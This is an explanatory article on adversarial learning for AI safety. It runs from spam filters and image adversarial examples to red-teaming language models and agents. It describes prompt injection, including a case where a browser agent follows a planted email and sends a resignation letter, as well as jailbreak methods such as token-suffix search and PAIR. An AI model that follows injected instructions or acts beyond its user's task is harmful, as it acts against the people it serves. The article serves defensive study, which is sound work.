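# Adversarial learning as a safety method: virtual adversaries in the development and deployment of AI systems

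## What a virtual adversary is and what it is used for

Adversarial learning is a family of machine-learning methods that set an artificial opponent against an AI system. The opponent, or virtual adversary, searches for inputs and situations in which the system fails. Developers use what it finds to test the system, fix particular faults, and train later versions to resist attack. The idea began with spam filters about twenty years ago, spread to image classifiers in the 2010s, and is now used mainly to protect language models and the agents built on them.

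A case from December 2025 shows the full cycle of attack, retraining and deployment. OpenAI had trained a language model to write emails and web pages that trick the browser agent in its Atlas product. The agent reads, clicks and types on a user's behalf. In a demonstration from OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the attacking model plants an email in the user's inbox. When the user later asks the agent for an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email, follows its instructions and sends the user's chief executive a resignation letter. OpenAI then trained the agent against attacks of this kind and released the retrained version to all Atlas users.

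The planted email is an indirect prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an agent will read, and the agent follows them instead of doing its user's task. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), attributes the weakness to agents combining the developer's trusted instructions and untrusted outside material into a single input. A jailbreak, by contrast, is a prompt from the user, written to make a model give help that its rules forbid, for instance by presenting the request as role-play.

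OpenAI trained its attacker by reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. The learner follows a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the policy is the model itself and the actions are the words it produces. After each attempt, the learner receives a reward, a number that measures how well the attempt went, and training makes the actions that received higher rewards more likely. An attacker might get 1 if the agent sends the resignation letter and 0 if it does not. Reinforcement learning suits the search for attacks because an attack may succeed only after the agent has taken dozens of steps, and nobody has to write example attacks in advance.

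### Chen's definition and three kinds of adversary

Pin-Yu Chen, a researcher at IBM, gives the broadest definition of adversarial learning as a safety tool. In *Computational Safety for Generative AI* (Chen, 2026; first posted in February 2025), he defines it as using a virtual adversary to look for ways an AI system might cause harm and to help reduce them, from the system's development through to its use. He draws on an earlier textbook, *Adversarial robustness for machine learning models* (Chen and Hsieh, 2023), which covers attack, defence and verification, mainly for image classifiers. *AI Maintenance* (Chen and Das, 2023) had already proposed using an adversary throughout a system's life, to generate hard cases for the model to learn from during development and to look for risks in the deployed model before they cause damage.

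Chen allows the adversary to take three forms, one of which is an optimisation algorithm. For example, Zou and colleagues' 2023 attack jailbreaks a language model by searching for a string of tokens, the word fragments the model processes and generates. The algorithm appends a suffix to a forbidden request and swaps the suffix's tokens one after another, keeping the swaps that make the model more likely to begin its answer with agreement.

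The adversary can also be another AI model. In PAIR, a method by Chao and colleagues, one language model writes a jailbreak, a second judges the target's reply, and the first uses the reply and the verdict to write a better prompt.

A virtual adversary can also be a training environment whose reward depends on safety. *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods* (2021) describes a very small one, in which an agent has to reach a goal while opponents move about the same simulated space. If the agent and an opponent end up in the same location, they have collided, which counts as a breach of safety. Some opponents patrol around the goal by a fixed rule. Another adapts to the agent's behaviour as it develops, using Q-learning, a kind of reinforcement learning that estimates how much reward each action will bring.

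These categories overlap (OpenAI's attacker is a model trained inside an environment), but they require different things from the developer. Token-swapping algorithms often need access to the target's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and they need many queries. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) point out in *GPT-Red*, their paper on OpenAI's large-scale trained attacker, that these algorithms' attacks also transfer poorly to new models. A language model that attacks by writing can work from the target's replies alone. An environment needs a simulator realistic enough that failures inside it are evidence of how the target would behave outside it.

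### Five activities

Chen lists five activities for the adversary: creating evaluation benchmarks, identifying vulnerabilities, dynamic red-teaming, model patching and system hardening.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a fixed way of scoring them. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for browser agents, contains 38,675 web pages with injected instructions, labeled by attack type, position on the page and the languages involved.

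Identifying a vulnerability means finding an attack that works and the conditions under which it works. One success is enough. If an attack can make an agent resign on its user's behalf, the agent has a problem whatever the attack's success rate. CAISI's staff looked for vulnerabilities in this way when they added new harms to AgentDojo, a public test suite for agents. They tried to make an agent run a program from an untrusted address, send out a user's data in bulk, and mail personalised phishing links to everyone the user was due to meet. They frequently succeeded at all three.

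Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before someone else does. It is dynamic when the attacker chooses each attempt based on how the target responded to the previous one. BrowseSafe-Adapt, a dynamic companion to the benchmark of web pages, runs the target agent on a page and rewrites the injection based on what the agent did.

Patching is a narrow repair that stops a known attack or class of attacks. Chen's example is a piece of defensive text that Xiong and colleagues add after every user query. Hardening changes the model, or the system around it, so that it also resists attacks not yet seen. Chen and Das compare it to fitting a car with winter tyres. The most direct form is adversarial training, in which developers train the model on attacks made to defeat it. Developers can also harden the system without changing the model. *WARD* (2026) describes a separate guard model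 that inspects web pages for injections before the agent acts, and trains the guard against an attacker that keeps adapting.

| Activity | Stage of the system's life | What the adversary delivers | Do the target's weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating benchmarks | Mostly development; reused at each release | A fixed, labelled set of attacks | No |
| Identifying vulnerabilities | Development and deployment | Working attacks, with a record of how the target failed | No |
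| Dynamic red-teaming | Before release and during operation | Attacks fitted to this target, and a success rate for a stated number of attempts | No |
| Patching | Mostly after a failure comes to light | The known attack that the repair must stop | Not with a filter or added instruction; yes with a small retraining |
| Hardening | Training, and retraining between releases | A continuing supply of new attacks | Yes in adversarial training; no if only a guard model learns |

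In practice, it is hard to tell patching from hardening, because a developer may intend a general defence and get a narrow one. The developer can find out which it is by testing the system on held-out attacks, which are used only to evaluate the repair and not to make it.

A single adversary can fit several rows of the table. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains an attacking model alongside the model being protected, then treats the finished attacker as a reusable tool for stress-testing and generating test cases. The tool would be just as useful to someone with malicious intentions, so the paper recommends keeping the attacker and its prompts in controlled settings.

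### The game between attacker and defender

Chen describes the contest as a two-player game between the adversary and the defender, which is the target system. Its standard formula is the one that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used for image classifiers:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

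- $\theta$ stands for the target's weights, which the defender chooses.
- $(x,y)$ is an ordinary case, an input with its correct answer, drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of cases the system should handle.
- $\delta$ is the attacker's change to the input, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes the attacker may make.
- $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the target's answer gets worse.
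- $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over cases.

In the formula, the inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted change to a given input that does the most harm for a given model. The outer minimum is the training, which chooses weights for which even that worst change does little. For a language agent, $x$ might be an inbox and $\delta$ a planted email, so the plus sign means altering the inbox, not adding numbers. The set $\mathcal{S}$ then contains the changes a realistic attacker could make, perhaps to one incoming message but never to the user's own instructions.

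If the value of the whole expression is close to zero, almost no permitted attack can succeed on the cases in $\mathcal{D}$. This guarantee covers only the attacks in $\mathcal{S}$, and it holds only if someone has found the inner maximum. With text, nobody can search all the possible messages. Any actual attacker finds some harmful $\delta$ rather than the worst one, so the loss it achieves is a lower bound on the true maximum. A low measured loss may be due to a strong defender or a weak attacker, and much of the work in this field is telling the two apart.

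The defender's loss also has to account for benign utility, the target's performance when nobody is attacking it, because a model that refuses every request is safe from jailbreaks but useless. Chen compared defences for Vicuna-7B, a small open language model, against six jailbreak attacks. Some defences, such as one that rewords each query several times and pools the answers, cut successful attacks further than their rivals but also reduced the model's score for answer quality by more than half. Wallace and colleagues include benign utility by rewarding the defender for both resisting the attack and finishing its original task, while the attacker earns reward for causing a valid failure.

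In practice, developers work in rounds, attacking the model and then improving it. *ReSI* (2026) describes a typical round. Developers use a collection of attack methods to try risky requests from a pool on the current model. They keep each attack that produced an unsafe answer, along with the answer, and use these pairs to guide the next round of improvement. Then they start the attacks again on the new model.

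RADAR, a detector of AI-written text by Hu and colleagues, shows the benefit of such rounds. Its adversary is a paraphraser, a model that rewrites AI text to evade the detector and is rewarded when it succeeds. Chen tested RADAR against an off-the-shelf commercial paraphraser that had not been used in training. He measured AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random AI text above a random human one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On paraphrased text, the best of the ordinary detectors fell from 0.904 to 0.426. RADAR was slightly less accurate on unaltered text, but paraphrasing did not lower its score, which went from 0.856 to 0.857. However, Chen's paraphraser was not built to beat RADAR.

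### The judge

Deciding whether an attack worked is trivial for an image classifier, because the label is either right or wrong. For a language model, it takes a judge, which can be a rule, a program or another model that reads the input and output and returns 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failed one. The simplest judges look for refusal phrases such as "Sorry". Chen notes that these can miss a jailbreak in which the target apologises and then helps anyway. Judges that are language models understand context better, but they have their own biases, and it is hard to see how they reach a verdict.

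The judge's verdicts are the attacker's reward and the defender's training data, so its errors harm the training of both. When the judge flags a harmless answer, the attacker is rewarded for a failed attack and learns to produce more like it, while the defender trains against a fault it does not have and may become needlessly cautious. When the judge misses a harmful answer, the attacker drops an attack that worked, and the defender gets no training against it.

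Errors also distort the usual score, the attack success rate, which is the share of test cases in which an attack makes the target fail. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write out the effect for one attempt per case:

$$\text{expected measured rate} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the true success rate, TPR is the share of successful attacks that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose half of the attacks on each of two systems succeed, and a judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. If the judge recognises 90% of the successful attacks on the first system and wrongly counts 30% of the failed ones as successes, the measured success rate is 60%. If the figures for the second system are 76% and 16%, the measured rate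 is 46%. The second system looks safer only because the judge makes different errors on it.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) suggests that such errors are large. Its team ran five attack methods on four open models and used one automatic judge to flag answers that looked harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of the flagged answers and found 1,437 harmful. Other widely used judges did little better than chance on a balanced sample of these answers, and on some behaviours they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. Error rates over all answers would surely be lower, because the sample contained only answers that had already misled one judge or were truly harmful, which makes them hard to tell apart. But a success rate counts these flagged answers as successful attacks. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the team corrected for false alarms.

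### What repeated attempts do to a success rate

A success rate means little without the number of attempts behind it. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability 1% and that attempts are independent. All of $N$ attempts fail with probability $0.99^N$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-0.99^{N}$$

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is just under 10% for 10 attempts and $1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63$, or 63%, for 100. Chouldechova and colleagues do the same calculation for 392 attempts and get 98%. They chose 392 because a published comparison had sampled that many answers per request for one jailbreak method but only one per request for another, and had reported the resulting success rates, 89% and 31%, as a difference between the methods. In their own experiment, they gave Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat model harmful requests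 without any jailbreak, 50 times each at a high randomness setting, and got at least one answer that counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model with about as many tries, though with a different judge.

Assuming that attempts are independent can lead to overestimating or underestimating an attacker's chance of success. If a system always gives the same answer to a prompt, sending that prompt a hundred times achieves no more than sending it once. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) therefore recommends reporting how many distinct answers the attempts produced. An attacker who learns from each reply can do better than the assumption predicts. Wallace and colleagues found that, with the same number of queries, an attacker that refined its prompts in sequence succeeded more often than one that made independent attempts.

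The probability of success also varies between requests. Suppose an attack works 10% of the time on one request in ten and never works on the other nine. The average rate for a single attempt is again 1%, but after 100 attempts it is only about 10%. For independent attempts with a 1% average, the highest possible rate after 100 attempts is 63%, and variation between requests can only lower it. In CAISI's figures, the average success rate on five malicious tasks rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every task had a 57% success rate per attempt, 25 independent attempts would have succeeded on practically all of them, so some tasks must have been far more resistant than others.

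In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this variation to forecast the share of requests still unbroken after $N$ attempts. In their model, this share shrinks roughly in proportion to $N^{-a}$, where the exponent $a$ is small if many requests are close to unbreakable. The attack method that works best with one attempt may therefore not work best with many. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, a method that only scrambles the surface of the prompt started behind a more sophisticated one but had overtaken it by 15 attempts.

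The same arithmetic applies to judges' errors. If a target never fails but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its harmless answers, independently each time, the measured attack success rate over 100 attempts would be 63%.

### How this differs from a one-off test

A one-off test is run once, or with a fixed set of attacks, and does not change in response to the target. Google's *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI*, a guide for developers, describes a typical procedure. The team writes down what the product must not do, finds or creates a set of difficult queries, collects and labels the answers, and reports the results so that colleagues can add filters or retrain the model. This procedure takes few resources and is repeatable, and the team can ask every model the same questions. Results from a responsive adversary are harder to compare across models, because it attacks each one differently.

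A fixed test set measures average performance. An assistant that handles 9,999 of 10,000 emails safely scores 99.99%, but an attacker who knows which email is the exception needs only that one. Chen and Das distinguish ordinary evaluation, which averages over a data set, from adversarial evaluation, which looks for the worst case among all plausible changes. They think a fixed benchmark can probably show that a model copes with natural variation in its inputs, but that worst-case claims require active probing.

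A fixed set of attacks also cannot adapt to the target's weaknesses. When CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute replaced the standard attacks with new ones written for one version of Anthropic's Claude, the attack success rate rose from 11% to 81%.

The two approaches also differ in what happens after a failure. Google's procedure leads to repairs, but the team makes them knowing the test queries, so a better score on the same test set may only mean that the product now handles those queries. An adversary that keeps producing new attacks can supply one batch for training and another for checking the repair.

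Finally, test results go out of date when a developer retrains the model or connects it to a new tool, or when someone publishes a new attack. Chen and Das call for inspection that is "continuous rather than one-shot", because a model can be fixed and later broken again. Benchmarks also get less informative as models become robust to the known attacks in them. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* identifies this as a key difficulty in measuring security. In the competition it analyses, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models and found at least one successful attack against every model.

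## 2004–2020: the adversary as an optimisation algorithm

### Spam filtering as a game

Spam filters were an early case of a machine-learning system whose opponents adapted to it. Simple filters worked well until spammers learned to add innocent words to their messages and break up suspicious ones with punctuation. Engineers then rebuilt the filters by hand, and the spammers found new tricks. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) proposed automating part of this rebuilding by treating spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer.

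The filter was naive Bayes, which scores each word by how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate mail, and flags any message whose total score is above a threshold. Each change to a message subtracts from the sender's payoff, and delivery adds a fixed amount. In the simplest version, each added word subtracts 1 and delivery adds 20, so the sender adds up to 20 words, starting with those that lower the total score most. With other kinds of changes, finding the disguise that subtracts least is harder, and the sender uses an optimisation algorithm. If even that disguise subtracts more than delivery adds, the sender leaves the message unchanged.

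An improved filter works out the sender's best move in advance. When a message $x'$ arrives, the filter considers every spam message $x$ that the sender would have turned into $x'$, and adds up their probabilities:

$$P_A(x'\mid \text{spam})=\sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'}P(x\mid \text{spam})$$

Here $A(x)$ is the message the sender would send in place of $x$. The filter then compares this probability with the probability of seeing $x'$ in legitimate mail.

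Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages, and all 481 when the sender added words. The improved filter missed 93 of the altered messages. It also let through the two legitimate messages that the ordinary filter had wrongly flagged. Skilful spammers rarely send undisguised spam, so a message that looks openly like spam is more likely to be legitimate. When the sender replaced words with synonyms instead, the improvement was smaller: the ordinary filter missed 408 spam messages and the improved filter missed 164.

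These results apply when the sender behaves exactly as the filter's design assumes, with full knowledge of the original filter but no knowledge that it has changed. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting, the game never settled. The sender added the most innocent-looking words until the filter learned that they appeared in spam, then switched to others. Once the old words began to look innocent again, the sender went back to them. The improved filter still beat the ordinary one in every round, but its performance kept swinging between two levels. A defender that learns only from the latest attacks can become vulnerable again to earlier ones.

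### Adversarial examples

Image classifiers turned out to have a similar weakness, and here the changes could be too small for people to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, called these altered images adversarial examples. They looked for the smallest change $r$ that makes a classifier $f$ give an image $x$ a chosen wrong label $l$:

$$\min_r \lVert r\rVert_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\;\; x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

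The last condition keeps all $m$ pixel values in the valid range. Finding an exact solution is infeasible for a deep network, so the team used a standard optimisation algorithm to balance the size of the change against the network's loss for the wrong label. The resulting changes made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label a series of unrelated pictures as ostriches.

Random testing would not have found this weakness. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1 reduced a network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet the network still got 51% right. Digits altered to fool one network could also fool others. A separately trained, smaller network misread 20.3% of the digits altered to fool a larger one, but none of the digits with slightly stronger random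 noise. An attacker can therefore use a substitute model to prepare attacks without access to the target.

Szegedy and colleagues also trained networks on adversarial examples. They kept a pool of these examples, continually replaced part of it, and mixed it into the training data. For a small MNIST network, the error rate on ordinary digits fell from 1.6% to below 1.2%. Searching for each example was too slow for large-scale training.

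### A one-step attack

A much faster attack came from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It is easiest to see in a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the weights are $(2,-1,0.5)$, the input is $(1,1,1)$, and a positive score means "cat". The score is

$$2\cdot 1-1\cdot 1+0.5\cdot 1=1.5$$

An attacker who may change each input by at most 0.5 should lower the inputs with positive weights and raise the one with a negative weight. The input becomes $(0.5,1.5,0.5)$ and the score becomes

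$$2\cdot 0.5-1\cdot 1.5+0.5\cdot 0.5=-0.25$$

The score has fallen by $0.5\times(2+1+0.5)=1.75$, the most that any permitted change can achieve, and the label has flipped. With more inputs, much smaller changes to each one are enough. If a model has 1,000 inputs and its weights have an average size of 1, changing each input by 0.01 can move the score by 10. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out.

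In a neural network, the weights on the inputs are not fixed, but the gradient does a similar job. It measures how much the loss $L$ rises or falls when each pixel changes slightly. The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by the same amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

This is the best possible attack within the limit if the model is linear. For a deep network, it is an approximation that takes one forward and one backward pass.

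With $\varepsilon=0.25$, the attack made one MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues then trained a network on original and attacked images in equal measure, generating fresh attacks as the network changed. This network misclassified 17.9% of attacked images. Networks trained with random noise of the same size still misclassified 86% to 90%, so the benefit came from choosing the changes adversarially. However, they tested the network with the same one-step attack they had used in training, so the 17.9% error rate was weak evidence of how it would perform against stronger attacks.

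Goodfellow and colleagues thought adversarial examples exist because neural networks behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against this explanation. The networks it examines are less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions, yet the attack still works.

### Training against a stronger attacker

Mądry and colleagues replaced the single large step with many small ones. To approximate the solution of their min-max formula, they repeat the following procedure:

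1. Take a batch of training images and start the attack on each at a random point within the permitted limit, so that no pixel differs from the original by more than $\varepsilon$.
2. Compute the gradient and move every pixel a small distance $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a pixel has moved beyond the limit, bring it back to the edge. This is called projection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
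5. Update the network's weights so that it does better on the altered images, using their correct labels. Then take another batch and attack the updated network.

Steps 2 and 3 make up projected gradient descent, or PGD, which in symbols is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big)$$

where $\Pi$ is the projection back into the permitted set $\mathcal{S}$ around the original image.

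Step 5 treats the attack as fixed, although changing the weights may change which attack is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions when the attacker has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, but in experiments the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training. To see whether PGD was missing much worse attacks, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were all similar. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

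They tested the method on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted change per pixel | 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1 | 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 |
| Steps per attack in training | 40 | 7 |
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Accuracy under a one-step attack | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| Accuracy under the strongest PGD attack tried | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 restarts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |

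The CIFAR-10 network looks ten points more robust against the one-step attack than against 20 steps of PGD. The choice of training attack matters even more. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on one-step attacks that could change the image by a large amount, the networks learned to handle only those attacks and had no resistance to PGD. Network size also mattered, since small networks trained against PGD sometimes ended up giving every image the same label. Training against PGD also takes much more computation. Seven attack steps and one weight update take about eight times as much as the update alone.

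### The cost in ordinary accuracy

With normal training, the same CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% accuracy on unaltered images, about eight points more than with adversarial training. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses an artificial classification task to explain how such a loss can be unavoidable.

In their task, each case has a label of +1 or −1. One strong feature, also +1 or −1, matches the label 95% of the time. There are also many weak features, each a random number that leans very slightly towards the label on average. One weak feature is almost useless, but averaging many of them removes most of the noise. If 10,000 weak features each have a mean of 0.03 in the label's direction and a standard deviation of 1, their average has the same mean but a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign is right more than 99% of the time. An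 attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 against the label moves that mean to −0.03, which makes the sign wrong more than 99% of the time. The same shift hardly affects the strong feature.

A classifier can thus get 95% from the strong feature, with or without an attacker, or use the weak features to do better on unaltered cases and become vulnerable. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier's ordinary error rate is $e$, its accuracy under attack is at most

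$$\frac{0.95}{1-0.95}\,e=19e$$

A model with 99% ordinary accuracy can therefore have at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. More training data cannot raise these limits, because they come from the task itself.

Real photographs may not have the same structure as the artificial task. No classifier can be both very accurate and robust on that task, but human vision suggests that one may exist for everyday images. Current training methods may still rely on fragile features where sturdier ones exist, and a model that has to give up the fragile ones will lose accuracy. With very little training data, however, adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy, most clearly on MNIST.

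### "Virtual adversarial training" is something narrower

The term "virtual adversary" is easily confused with virtual adversarial training, which Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Virtual Adversarial Training*. Their aim was to improve accuracy, especially when much of the training data has no labels. A standard attack needs the correct label, because it tries to raise the loss for that label. Miyato and colleagues instead look for the small change that most alters the model's own prediction:

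$$r_{\text{adv}}=\arg\max_{\lVert r\rVert\le\varepsilon} D\big[p_\theta(y\mid x),\;p_\theta(y\mid x+r)\big]$$

Here $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the set of probabilities the model assigns to the possible labels, and $D$ measures how far apart two such sets are. Training then makes the two predictions more alike. The method needs fairly little computation. *Small Data Challenges in Big Data Era* (2019), a survey of learning with few labels, describes how a short iterative calculation finds the direction of greatest change.

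"Virtual" here means the training uses the model's predictions in place of labels. If the model already mistakes a dog for a cat, the training makes that mistake more stable. Miyato's algorithm counts as a virtual adversary in Chen's broader sense, though its main purpose is to learn from unlabelled data, not to find failures.

### Attacks made for each defence

Adversarial training was slow and reduced accuracy, so researchers looked for alternatives, and many reported impressive results. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, whose developers all claimed they could resist an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients. The networks still had adversarial examples, but an attacker could no longer find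 them by following the gradient. The team broke six of these seven defences completely and one partly.

One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The row changes in jumps, so the attacker has no usable gradient. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images. Athalye and colleagues ran images through the real encoding but used a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. Accuracy fell to 30%, lower than adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The designers had trained their network against an attack too weak to prepare it for this one.

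Another defence resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Its designers had said that an attack covering many of these random choices was "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random resizings and paddings, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

Mądry's training held up. Athalye and colleagues list it at 47% on CIFAR-10 and could not disprove its original claims.

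They also describe signs that a defence is only hiding its gradients. A one-step attack may work better than a multi-step one, or an attack without access to the model may beat one with full access. Random search may find adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. The attack's success rate may also stay below 100% when the attacker can change the image without limit, even though such an attacker should always succeed because they could replace the whole image.

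Athalye and colleagues recommend testing every defence with an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs after the defence is complete, knowing how it works. The attacker has to respect only the limits in the threat model, the stated assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do. If the developers later change the defence, they need a new adaptive attack.

Researchers quickly adopted the rule, and the share of defences that their designers had tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all 13 defences they took from leading conferences. Most of the designers had tried adaptive attacks, but they had often reused one built for an earlier defence without working out how to attack the new defence.

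One of the 13, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest signals in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. This makes the output jump when the image changes slightly, so the gradient at any one point is little use to an attacker. Combined with adversarial training, the defence had a reported accuracy of 50.0% under attack. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points near the image, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

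Another of the defences adds noise to an image and flags it as adversarial if the classifier's scores shift in an unusual way. Its reported detection rate of 71.4% was measured against standard attacks, which made images that were either unusually close to the boundary between two classes or unusually far beyond it. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until its scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. After they adjusted the attack for the added noise, the detector caught none of the altered images.

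A third defence used so much randomness that the classifier sometimes gave different answers for the same image. It misclassified unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit an image until the classifier got it wrong.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". They used existing optimisation methods throughout, but had to study each defence to decide what to optimise. No single attack would have broken all 13 defences. They accept that some of the underlying ideas might help in another form, but the published tests had not shown that these ideas helped. In 2025, researchers obtained a similar result with defences for language models.

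### Certified robustness

A classifier that withstands one attack may still fail against a better one. Certified defences avoid this problem by proving that no change to the input below a certain size can alter the classifier's answer, which puts an upper limit on the damage an attacker can do.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) presents a method that works with any classifier. It makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and returns the class that the original classifier chooses most often. A small change to the image shifts the noisy copies by much less than the noise spreads them out, so most of the copies could have come from either version of the image and the vote cannot change much.

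Suppose that the classifier gives the most common class with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the answer stays the same for every change smaller than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the radius $R$ is $0.25\times(1.28+1.28)=0.64$. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed from these probabilities alone. Nobody can compute the probabilities exactly, so the method estimates them from a sample and accepts a small, chosen risk that the certificate is wrong.

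The radius measures the total size of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the results were:

| Radius | Images classified correctly with a certificate | Ordinary accuracy of the same classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

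These radii are small. Within a radius of 1.0, an attacker can change 1,000 pixel values by 8 levels each on the usual scale of 0 to 255, or every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by less than one level. The standard ImageNet robustness test allows a change of 4 levels to every value, which is a distance of about 6, twice the largest radius in the table. The certificate also does not cover other changes, such as rotating the photograph, if they alter the pixels by more than the radius.

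### Image robustness in 2026

The scores from 2017 are well out of date. Researchers usually compare image defences on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that AutoAttack's designers retested more than 50 defended models and found that published results had often overstated robustness by more than ten percentage points.

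*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 186 models from the leaderboard, the newest from 2024. The most robust model on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, classified 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under attack. Mądry's network had classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly and 45.8% under a weaker attack that was allowed to change the images by the same amount. The most robust model still fails on about a quarter of images under attack, and it is less accurate on unaltered images than the best ordinary model, which classifies 99.5% of them correctly.

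On ImageNet, the 30 robust models averaged 73.1% accuracy on unaltered images and 46.7% under attack. Bunzel also compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same architecture, which is a fairer way to measure how much accuracy is lost by making a model robust. On average, the robust models were about 8 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and 14 points less on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes to CIFAR-10's ten.

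All these scores assume one kind of attack with a fixed limit. *Auto-ART* also describes a benchmark that ran nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths against 16 models. In the worst case, accuracy was below random guessing. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about defences for models that handle both images and text. Adversarial training still works against the kinds of attack used in training, but it becomes harder to use as models grow and is much less effective against other kinds. No available defence combines practical robustness with proven guarantees at the scale of deployed systems.

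## 2015–2024: adversaries trained in simulators to cause failures

From 2015, researchers trained agents in simulators to find sequences of events that lead to failures, by rewarding them for accidents. An image classifier handles one picture at a time, but an adversary for a car's controller has to find a sequence because the controller acts many times a second and its failures can build up over a series of steps.

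### One cycle of the search

The small simulated world in *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods* is a grid of 36 squares. The target starts in one corner and has to reach the opposite one. It receives −1 for each move, 100 for reaching the goal and −100 for a collision. The adversary receives 100 for a collision and 0 otherwise. One cycle might go like this:

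1. The target is two squares to the left of the goal, and the adversary is directly above the square between them.
2. The adversary moves down.
3. The target takes the shortest route and moves right, into the same square.
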